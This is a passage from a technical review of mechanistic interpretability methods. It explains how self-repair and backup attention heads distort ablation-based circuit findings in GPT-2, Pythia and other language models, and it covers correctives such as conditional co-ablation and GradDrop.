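and the interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is zero if the head contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing. The table shows two simple cases in which it isn't, for a model where heads A and B can produce an answer worth 1 logit.

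| What the answer requires | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both heads | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Self-repair compares the damage from removing a head with the head's direct effect, so it is a different quantity from the interaction. But heads with strong self-repair will tend to have a negative interaction, because removing one does little damage while restoring one alone helps a lot.

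Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-task sentences, using three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its noising effect, 0.294, ranked only twelfth. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. If researchers kept only the 26 heads with the largest noising effects, to match the size of the known circuit, they would miss at least one of these backups.

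Denoising has the opposite weakness, because it can miss heads that noising finds. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them ranks that high by denoising. These heads help only through later heads, and restoring one of them in the corrupted sentence doesn't restore the rest of the chain. Two research teams could therefore report different circuits for the same model just because one removed heads and the other restored them.

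The two rankings also differ more in some models than in others. On the name task, the rank correlation between them across all heads was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The study also covers Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

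The choice of corrupted sentence matters as well. When the corrupted sentences only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with the formula

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two sentences, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ measures how curved the later computation is on average. Similar sentences make both changes small, and a linear computation makes $\bar{H}$ zero.

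The rankings can agree and still both be incomplete. When the corrupted text swaps the names, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. A replication that changes both the model and the corrupted text can't show which change removed a head from its list.

### Parts that matter only together

A backup head contributes little in the intact model, so ablating heads one at a time will usually miss it. The standard remedy is to ablate the main heads first, but this may not be enough. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the noising effect of backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24. But the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02, although these are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers.

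Wang and colleagues had classified these three heads as backups by their direct effects after mean ablation. Noising measures total effect, so the remaining heads may have compensated for each backup, just as the backups compensate for the name movers. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies also used different kinds of ablation.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a stronger case of joint importance in small transformers with 16 heads and four MLP layers. Ye trained ten of them from different random starts to sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Ye ranked the components by the size of their gradients (how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a component's weights) and by the loss of accuracy after mean ablation. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.27, compared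 with 0.72 for models that reversed lists.

Ye uses the term "gradient bloats" for components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating all of a model's bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure divides the group's loss by the average loss from ablating one component. The published counts give an average of 3.5 such heads per model, so their separate losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is closer to four times that sum, or less if the group also included MLP layers.

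Ye concludes that redundancy makes gradients misleading, and treats the single ablations as the true measure of importance. The joint ablation suggests almost the reverse, because the gradients had ranked these components highly and they do matter as a group, which ablating them one at a time had hidden. The correlation was also negative in only one of the ten sorting models, so the rankings do not usually invert.

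It is also unclear how much of this redundancy is self-repair, because Ye measured accuracy and not direct effects.

Ye's ten models shared an architecture and a task, yet their joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points. A replication could therefore find a difference that large between two models from different families for reasons unrelated to family. Matching heads by number doesn't help either. Heads 1.1 and 1.3 were each bloats in 6 of the 10 models, which Ye takes as a sign of stable roles. But this is about what chance would produce, since 21 of the 40 heads in that layer across the ten models were bloats. Ye leaves open whether pretrained language models show the same pattern.

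### Damage that exceeds a circuit's contribution

Ablating only the heads in a circuit can do more damage than ablating every attention head in the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's name circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

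The other 118 heads explain the gap. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they normally help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so in that case they push the model towards the wrong name. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, which is more than GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 in the original study, so the model without its circuit probably preferred the wrong name.

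About 1.08 logits of the damage therefore come from the other heads, not from losing the circuit's own contribution. If the remaining heads in another model family stayed neutral after the same ablation, the damage would be smaller, and a researcher might conclude that its circuit was less important.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

Replications often compare the faithfulness of circuits instead of single heads. Faithfulness is usually the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit retains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recalculated this score, originally 87%, for the name circuit in GPT-2 small, varying one methodological choice at a time.

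| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

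The last change is in how the results are averaged, and the experiment stays the same. Suppose the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. In the real data, a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands.

Miller and colleagues did not measure self-repair, but they show that some of these differences would occur without it. They use Tracr models, which are small transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One such model uses information about token positions that is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection carrying it counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection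 seems unnecessary. The two methods therefore find different circuits, each correct for a slightly different task.

Seven earlier circuit studies they surveyed each used a different combination of choices. If two of these studies had examined the same task in different model families, a gap between their faithfulness scores would have been hard to attribute to the models.

Tracr models are also poorly suited to studying the distortions that self-repair causes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 Tracr programs, so a method that recovers these circuits perfectly may still miss backups in a trained model.

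### A real case: circuits across Pythia sizes

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits for the name task and three others across Pythia's sizes and training checkpoints. They found that individual heads change roles while the overall algorithm remains. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took on the role. Someone who ablated the same head at a later checkpoint might therefore think that the mechanism had disappeared. (This replacement happens through changes in the weights, so it isn't self-repair as defined here, though the study suggests that self-repair may help to keep performance stable.)

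Their measures differ in how much repair can affect them:

| Measure | How they obtained it | Exposure to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Name-copying, induction and duplicate-token scores | The head's weights or attention on test inputs | Very low, because nothing is ablated |
| Share of the direct effect on the answer | Path patching with the other heads locked | Limited to MLP layers and normalization |
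| Share of the signal that reaches the name movers or S-inhibition heads | Path patching through those heads | Moderate, because components after them can respond |
| Circuit membership | Gradient-based estimate of the effect of corrupting each connection | High, because the estimate includes later responses |
| Circuit size and overlap between checkpoints | Smallest circuit found with 80% of the model's performance | High, because both depend on membership |

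The evidence for a stable algorithm comes mainly from the path-patching shares. At each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of the heads with known roles by the effect of all heads that could influence that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads that write to the output. This division removes some of the bias from self-repair. If self-repair offsets the same fraction $r$ of both effects, the factor $1 - r$ cancels.

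These results cover models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues found that repair dropped sharply between two sizes in this range, but the shares stayed high on both sides of the drop. This is fairly good evidence that two models can repair very different amounts of damage while using much the same algorithm.

The shares could still hide differences between models. The direct-effect share ignores signs and counts name movers and copy suppression heads together, so a model that relied mostly on copying could have the same share as one that relied mostly on suppression. The circuits do differ in at least one way, as the larger models' circuits include duplicate-token heads and the 160M model's does not.

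Self-repair makes the finding that larger models have larger circuits harder to interpret, because it could bias circuit size in either direction. Strong repair can lower the scores of a name mover's connections. The search adds connections in order of their scores, so it might add many minor ones before it includes the name mover, which would make the circuit larger. Or the minor connections might reach 80% without the name mover, and the circuit would be small but lack a main head.

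The 80% requirement doesn't detect missing backup heads either, because a circuit can meet it without them. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't ensure their circuits are complete, and note that researchers seldom use Wang and colleagues' completeness test because it is complex and resource-intensive. They also note that their results come from one model family and may not apply to others.

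### Comparisons between families

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) shows how much faithfulness scores can differ between two model families. It studies how Pythia 70M and a Gemma model process ambiguous sentences, using circuits made of learned features instead of attention heads. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. For one type of sentence, the Pythia circuit scored 3.48 and the Gemma circuit scored 0.23. For another type, the Gemma circuit scored 0.07.

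A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the answer, and below 1 if it leaves out components that support it, so these scores don't establish that Pythia has the mechanism and Gemma lacks it. The paper suggests that the Gemma circuit needs many more features.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses denoising to compare four families of models that answer questions about images. The researchers added enough noise to the image input to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time. They divided each component's effect by the total effect of the noise, which adjusts for how much the image matters in each model.

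Restoring a component in a noised run, instead of ablating it, can show its full effect even if it has a backup, as long as the noise has disabled the backup too. But later components can still change their output in response. If restoring a component adds 1 logit in each of two models, and a suppression head in one of them then subtracts 0.5, the component looks half as important in that model. Dividing by the total effect corrects this only if the same suppression also halves the total effect.

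### Does a heavy tail protect circuit studies?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may harm circuit studies less than these cases suggest, because such studies need to decide only whether a component belongs to a circuit, not exactly how much it contributes. Importance is also extremely heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering a great deal and most hardly at all, so an important head should still stand out even if repair hides a large fraction of its effect.

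The bias formula shows when this works. Suppose a study includes every head whose observed effect is at least $t$. A head with direct effect $d$ qualifies if

$$r \le 1 - \frac{t}{d}$$

A head with twice the effect required for inclusion in the circuit drops out once self-repair compensates for more than 50% of its loss, but this threshold rises to 90% for a head with ten times the required effect.

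Name mover 9.9 supports the argument. Its noising effect is 89% smaller than its denoising effect, but it ranks 12th, so it would still be in a circuit of 26 heads. The argument doesn't extend to the backups, whose effects are already small in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda accept two exceptions to their reply. Repair can be complete or excessive on some narrow sets of texts or with some tools, and borderline heads may fall on the wrong side of the threshold if the model repairs them by different amounts. The first exception matters a lot for replication because circuit studies typically use narrow sets of texts. On the name task, three of the Pythia models did slightly better without their main retrieval heads, so a test based on damage would have rejected those heads as a group at any positive threshold.

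The tail may also be lighter in larger Pythia models, where Tigges and colleagues found more heads sharing the same role. Suppose two heads in a small model contribute 0.5 logits each, while twenty heads in a large model contribute 0.05 each. With a threshold of 0.04 logits, ablation detects the small model's heads unless self-repair offsets more than 92% of their contribution, but it misses all of the large model's heads once self-repair offsets more than 20%. A fixed threshold could therefore miss the large model's whole mechanism even if that model repairs much less, as the larger Pythia models did.

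Even with a heavy tail, breakage can push a minor head above the threshold. Besides listing the members, replications usually compare how much the heads contribute, which ones rank first or how many a model needs, and all of these can change with $r$ even when the list stays the same.

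## Measurements that account for self-repair

The observed effect of ablating a head is a single number that depends on two unknowns, the head's direct effect and the fraction $r$ of that effect repaired by the rest of the model. Researchers can separate the two by measuring the direct effect without ablating anything, or by preventing the rest of the model from responding to the ablation. Identifying which components do the repair takes further experiments.

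### Reading direct effects

Researchers can measure every component's direct effect in a single run of the intact model, where no ablation has triggered self-repair. If they then ablate a head, they can measure the self-repair by subtracting the resulting drop in output from the head's direct effect.

Direct effects should also be additive. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested this by replacing the outputs of ten MLP neurons only along their direct route to the logits. The effect of replacing all ten at once equaled the sum of their separate effects.

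Direct readings miss components that work only through others. They also become less reliable further from the end of the model. Ahmad and colleagues say this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

A direct effect measured after an ablation also depends on which run's divisor is used. Gong and colleagues use each run's own divisor, so if the divisor shrinks by 5% after the ablation, a head that writes the same vector in both runs seems to contribute about 5% more. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by using the intact run's divisor for both measurements.

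### Freezing the components that respond

Freezing, which Gong and colleagues applied to the backup heads, compares an ablated run in which the chosen components can respond with one in which they keep their outputs from the intact model. The choice of components determines what the comparison measures. If researchers freeze every later component, for example, only normalization can still respond. Each extra condition requires only one more run per prompt.

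Gupta and colleagues used several controls that other studies could copy. To check whether the replacement itself does damage, they replaced intact outputs with identical copies, which should change nothing, and froze heads that hardly respond. They also remeasured the deficit in every condition, which revealed the small shift in the 1.4B model.

A null result from freezing one head is weak evidence that the head plays no part in self-repair. Suppose two later heads can each restore a missing logit, and the second acts only if the first has not. Freezing the first has no visible effect because the second restores the logit, and freezing the second has none because the first has already restored it. The loss appears only when both are frozen. The frozen run is also artificial, because the backup heads keep writing what they wrote when the name movers were still copying the name.

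### Path patching

Path patching changes a component's output only along a chosen route. Wang and colleagues used it to find the heads that act on the logits, but it can also test whether one head (the sender) influences another (the receiver). *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces the method to their work and to *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). In outline, it works like this:

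1. Run the model on the original text and on an altered text with a different answer, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original text with the sender's output from the altered text, holding the components off the chosen route at their original outputs. Store the receiver's resulting activation.
3. Run the original text once more, insert only that stored activation, and let everything after the receiver recompute.

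Path patching changes the output of one component, the sender, only where it feeds into another, the receiver. The resulting change in the model's answer shows how much the sender matters through that receiver, so the method can find heads that have no direct effect on the answer. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how a model completes syllogisms, used path patching to link one late head to four earlier ones, whose attention patterns confirmed that they were induction heads.

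The second step prevents repair between the sender and the receiver, but components after the receiver can still respond in the third step. For example, a suppression head might subtract less, which would make the route look weaker than it is. Researchers can freeze these later components too, but the measurement then excludes the receiver's effects through them.

The other drawback is the number of routes to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which the second head is in a later layer than the first. Researchers therefore usually work backwards from the output and test only routes into heads they have already found. This search may miss a backup head that is inactive in the intact model.

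### Ablating heads together

Ablating one head at a time can miss a head's contribution when another head compensates. In a toy model, heads A and B can each raise the answer's logit by 1, but B does so only when A's output is missing.

| Heads ablated | Answer's logit | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

The effects of ablating A and B separately add up to 0, while ablating them together has an effect of 1. Measuring direct effects in the intact model would identify A, which contributes 1, but not B, which contributes 0, so only the joint ablation shows that B matters.

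The table doesn't show how B matters, however. Suppose instead that A and B both always write 1, and a suppression head subtracts 1 whenever both are present. This model produces the same table, but through release instead of recruitment. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to ablate A and measure the direct effects of the other heads. B's contribution rises from 0 to 1 in the first model, while in the second it stays at 1 and the suppression head's contribution goes from −1 to 0.

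Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and the name task involves eleven heads, counting the main heads and their backups.

Comparing each head's noising and denoising effects takes less compute and gives a clue to whether heads back each other up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationships between components as AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an OR gate either head is enough, as in the toy model, and in an AND gate both are necessary, so the noising and denoising effects differ. In an ADDER gate each head contributes a share, and both effects equal that share (0.5, for example). According to Gong and colleagues' summary of the study, standard searches can miss OR-like routes, and Chen and colleagues recover them by combining noising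 and denoising tests.

This requires two tests per component instead of one, still far fewer than testing all pairs would require. But partly repaired heads fall between the ideal gates, and the suppression model above also behaves like an OR gate. The gate describes how the output depends on the heads, so researchers still need to measure direct effects to identify which components changed.

### Conditional co-ablation

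If researchers already know the main heads, they don't need to try every combination. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads whose importance grows once a known set $S$ is gone. For each remaining head $u$, it works as follows:

1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate all of $S$ together and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
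3. Ablate $u$ as well, and record the change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

With $z_M$ for the logits when the heads in $M$ are ablated, the score is

$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

The size of a change $v$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

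where $v_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit and $p_i$ is the token's probability in the intact model. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Shifting every logit equally counts for nothing, and changes to tokens that the model considers very unlikely count for little. The formula doesn't mention the right answer, so the method also works on text without one.

A head that matters equally before and after $S$ is removed scores zero, however important it is. In the toy model with A as the known head, B has a positive score and an irrelevant head scores zero.

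#### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores cannot separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their construction is essentially this. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let the answer's logit be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $b$ is the backup's activation, which is 1. An irrelevant head also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model $1 - q$ is zero, so changing $b$ changes nothing. The two heads have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (also zero), and any score calculated from these three quantities must rank them equally. Once the main heads are gone, the logit is simply $b$, so ablating the backup costs a whole logit and ablating the other head costs nothing.

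The proof that an intact model can lack the information needed to find backups covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores that look at each head by itself. An intact model can still contain enough information to find real backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and by how strongly they attend to the right name. Both rankings found the known backups about as well as conditional co-ablation did, without any ablation. However, the first benefited from all the backups being in the last three layers, and the second requires knowing what the heads do.

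#### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

The main test was whether the method, given the three name movers, would rank Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads above the other 133 heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The pass counts in the table exclude the intact run that the methods share.

| Ranking | State of the model | Forward passes | Backward passes | AUC |
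|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 141 | 0 | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 12 | 12 | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing $S$ | Name movers ablated | 142 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 283 | 0 | 0.941 |

(Attribution patching and GradDrop are gradient methods, explained below.)

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues took the same difference between GradDrop scores, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. The computation is also manageable, since scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

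The ranking has errors near the top despite an AUC of 0.941, because so few heads are backups. Only six of the 20 highest-scoring heads were on Wang and colleagues' list of backups, and only four of the top eight. The other four of those eight may also take part in the repair, since freezing the top eight lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups.

The method is designed to detect recruitment and can miss release. A copy suppression head that subtracts less after the ablation has a smaller effect than before, which tends to make its score negative. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct effect, which gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.971 and repeatedly selected the negative name mover 10.7. They cite this selection as a sign that the ranking doesn't isolate the backup branch, but 10.7 does contribute to the repair. Researchers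 who want to find all compensation, including release, would do better to use direct effects.

#### What happens with the wrong main heads

Any ablation disturbs a model, so the rise in the backups' scores could be a general reaction to damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and depth. With these sets as $S$, the AUC for the known backups averaged 0.40, below chance. This is good evidence that the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to the amount of damage.

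A comparison between model families also depends on choosing the main heads correctly in each. Using only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads did more harm, with the AUC falling to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. In an unfamiliar model, a short list of confident choices is therefore safer than a long one.

#### Does the larger circuit behave like the model?

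Gong and colleagues next added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They used a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which compares how far the logit difference falls in the model and in the circuit when the name movers are removed. The gap between the two falls, or incompleteness, was 0.47 before any heads were added, 0.24 with the top eight, and 0.50 with eight random heads instead.

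A small gap does not prove that the right heads have been added, because incompleteness compares two averages, and quite different heads can make them match. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal of $S$ reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although that selection contained just one known backup and freezing it caused a drop of only 0.03 logits. The circuit with the documented backups had an incompleteness of 0.30, worse than both other selections.

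A second test compared removing the name movers and the eight selected heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the ranking without subtraction. Conditional co-ablation therefore does better than chance on this test, but a gap of 0.99 is large relative to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57.

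### Tests beyond the name movers

The wider tests are much less convincing than the results on the name movers. One test covered four sets of main heads: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. After ablating each set, Gong and colleagues froze the other heads one at a time and measured each head's repair by the further fall in performance. They then compared these measurements with the conditional co-ablation scores on separate texts, using three versions of the text for each set.

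The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201), which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.193 for the induction heads, but 0.066 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. Freezing heads individually can hide their role, as in the example above, so the measure of repair may partly explain the weak correlation. The 12 cases aren't independent, and they appear to come only from GPT-2 small, so they don't show whether the result holds in other model families.

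The cross-family test used eight models and repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the main set. For each method, they added the ten heads it selected and ablated all 14 together. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating the main set plus ten random heads, so a score of 1 means the method did no better than chance. The last column gives a tougher comparison, in which the ten extra heads are the model's next-strongest induction heads.

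| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | GradDrop | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
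| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 | 3.75 |
| Average without Qwen | 3.55 | 4.41 | 3.76 | 3.77 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models, which span six families. It beat the next induction heads in only five, losing in Pythia 160M, GPT-Neo and OLMo 2. Its average over families is also slightly below GradDrop's. Gong and colleagues point out that it still beats random heads comfortably when Qwen is excluded, at 3.55. But all three alternatives, including ordinary single ablation, do better than it without Qwen (last row, calculated from their figures).

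A more basic problem with using this test as evidence of repair is that it favors the heads whose ablation causes the most damage, and ablating a head that was already important in the intact model causes damage even if the head isn't a backup. Gong and colleagues reject damage as a criterion on the name task, because the GradDrop selection did the most harm there while resembling the known backups least. The cross-family results show that the method can find heads that matter for induction, but they don't establish that those heads compensate for the main ones.

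### Correcting gradient estimates

Separate ablations become too expensive when the components are numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a text of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

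Here $a$ is a component's activation on each text and $L$ is the performance measure. The estimate assumes that $L$ changes linearly with $a$.

Self-repair makes small errors in this assumption serious, because a component's indirect effect offsets its direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. A search that keeps only the components with the highest estimates would then miss this one.

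#### GradDrop

GradDrop reduces this cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For a model with $L$ layers, it divides their sum by $L-1$ rather than $L$, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer removes the component's direct effect.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. The exact match with the true total is a coincidence, but the component's estimated effect is now large enough to notice.

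Kramár and colleagues found three neurons in Pythia 12B whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated, an error that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as one would expect if later components were cancelling them. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, or about half as much computation if intermediate results are reused. It helps less when researchers average over many texts, because the cancellation tends to vary from text to text. For attention heads in that situation, Kramár and colleagues recommend using, without GradDrop, another of their corrections, which recalculates the attention weights.

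GradDrop also estimates the total effect, which self-repair has already reduced. In the example, a perfect estimate would be 0.10, although the direct effect is 1.00. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect GradDrop to mitigate it somewhat, because one of the estimates it averages leaves out the compensating layer. GradDrop also works on the intact model, so it can miss dormant backups, as its AUC of 0.665 suggests.

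#### GIM and curvature

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses compensation inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights add up to 1. If two positions hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.5, removing one raises the other's weight to nearly 1, and the head's output hardly changes. Both positions then look unimportant, and so do the earlier components that made the head attend to them. The paper's method, GIM, changes the backward pass to account for such interactions. Gong and colleagues cite GIM but did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how well GIM would find the name movers' backups.

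*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. To limit computation, the method corrects only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Correcting 7% of components in Pythia 410M reduced the median error by 10%, and correcting 19% in Gemma 2 2B reduced it by 30%. Both the improvement in accuracy and the extra computation can therefore differ between families, and researchers who compare families using gradient estimates should check a sample of those estimates against real ablations in every model.

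### What a comparison between families should report

Here are invented results for two models in which a researcher has found heads with the same function.

| Model | Heads ablated | Direct effect lost | Fall in the logit difference | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| X | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The three ablated heads in X have more than twice the direct effect of the three in Y, but ablating them lowers the logit difference less. Someone who measured only this fall would conclude that the mechanism matters more in Y. Comparing self-repair requires the last two rows, where both models have lost 0.4 logits. X repairs all of that loss and Y repairs a quarter of it.

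A comparison between families should therefore report at least the following for each model:

- **The heads and how the researchers chose them.** The choice should rest on what the heads do, with one set of texts for choosing them and another for measuring the effects.
- **The direct effect lost, in logits and as a share of the intact score.** The report should also say which normalization divisor it uses.
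- **The total effect at the same deficit.** Several deficits are better than one. Gupta and colleagues aimed for about 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 logits.
- **The repair, divided into release, recruitment and normalization.** Freezing the main responders is a useful addition, because net figures can hide opposing changes.
- **The joint effect of the main heads and their suspected backups.** This needs a comparison with random heads and with similar heads that the method did not select.
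- **The kind of ablation and the spread of the results.** Where possible, the spread should cover different training runs as well as different texts.

Equal deficits are meaningful only if the heads act directly on the answer. McDougall and colleagues found that every head in Llama 2 had a small direct effect on the name task, so ablating even many of them might not produce the deficit that ablating three name movers produces in GPT-2 small. If so, researchers should report the largest deficit they reached and use path patching to look for indirect paths from the heads to the answer. A small deficit would be weak evidence about whether the mechanism is present.
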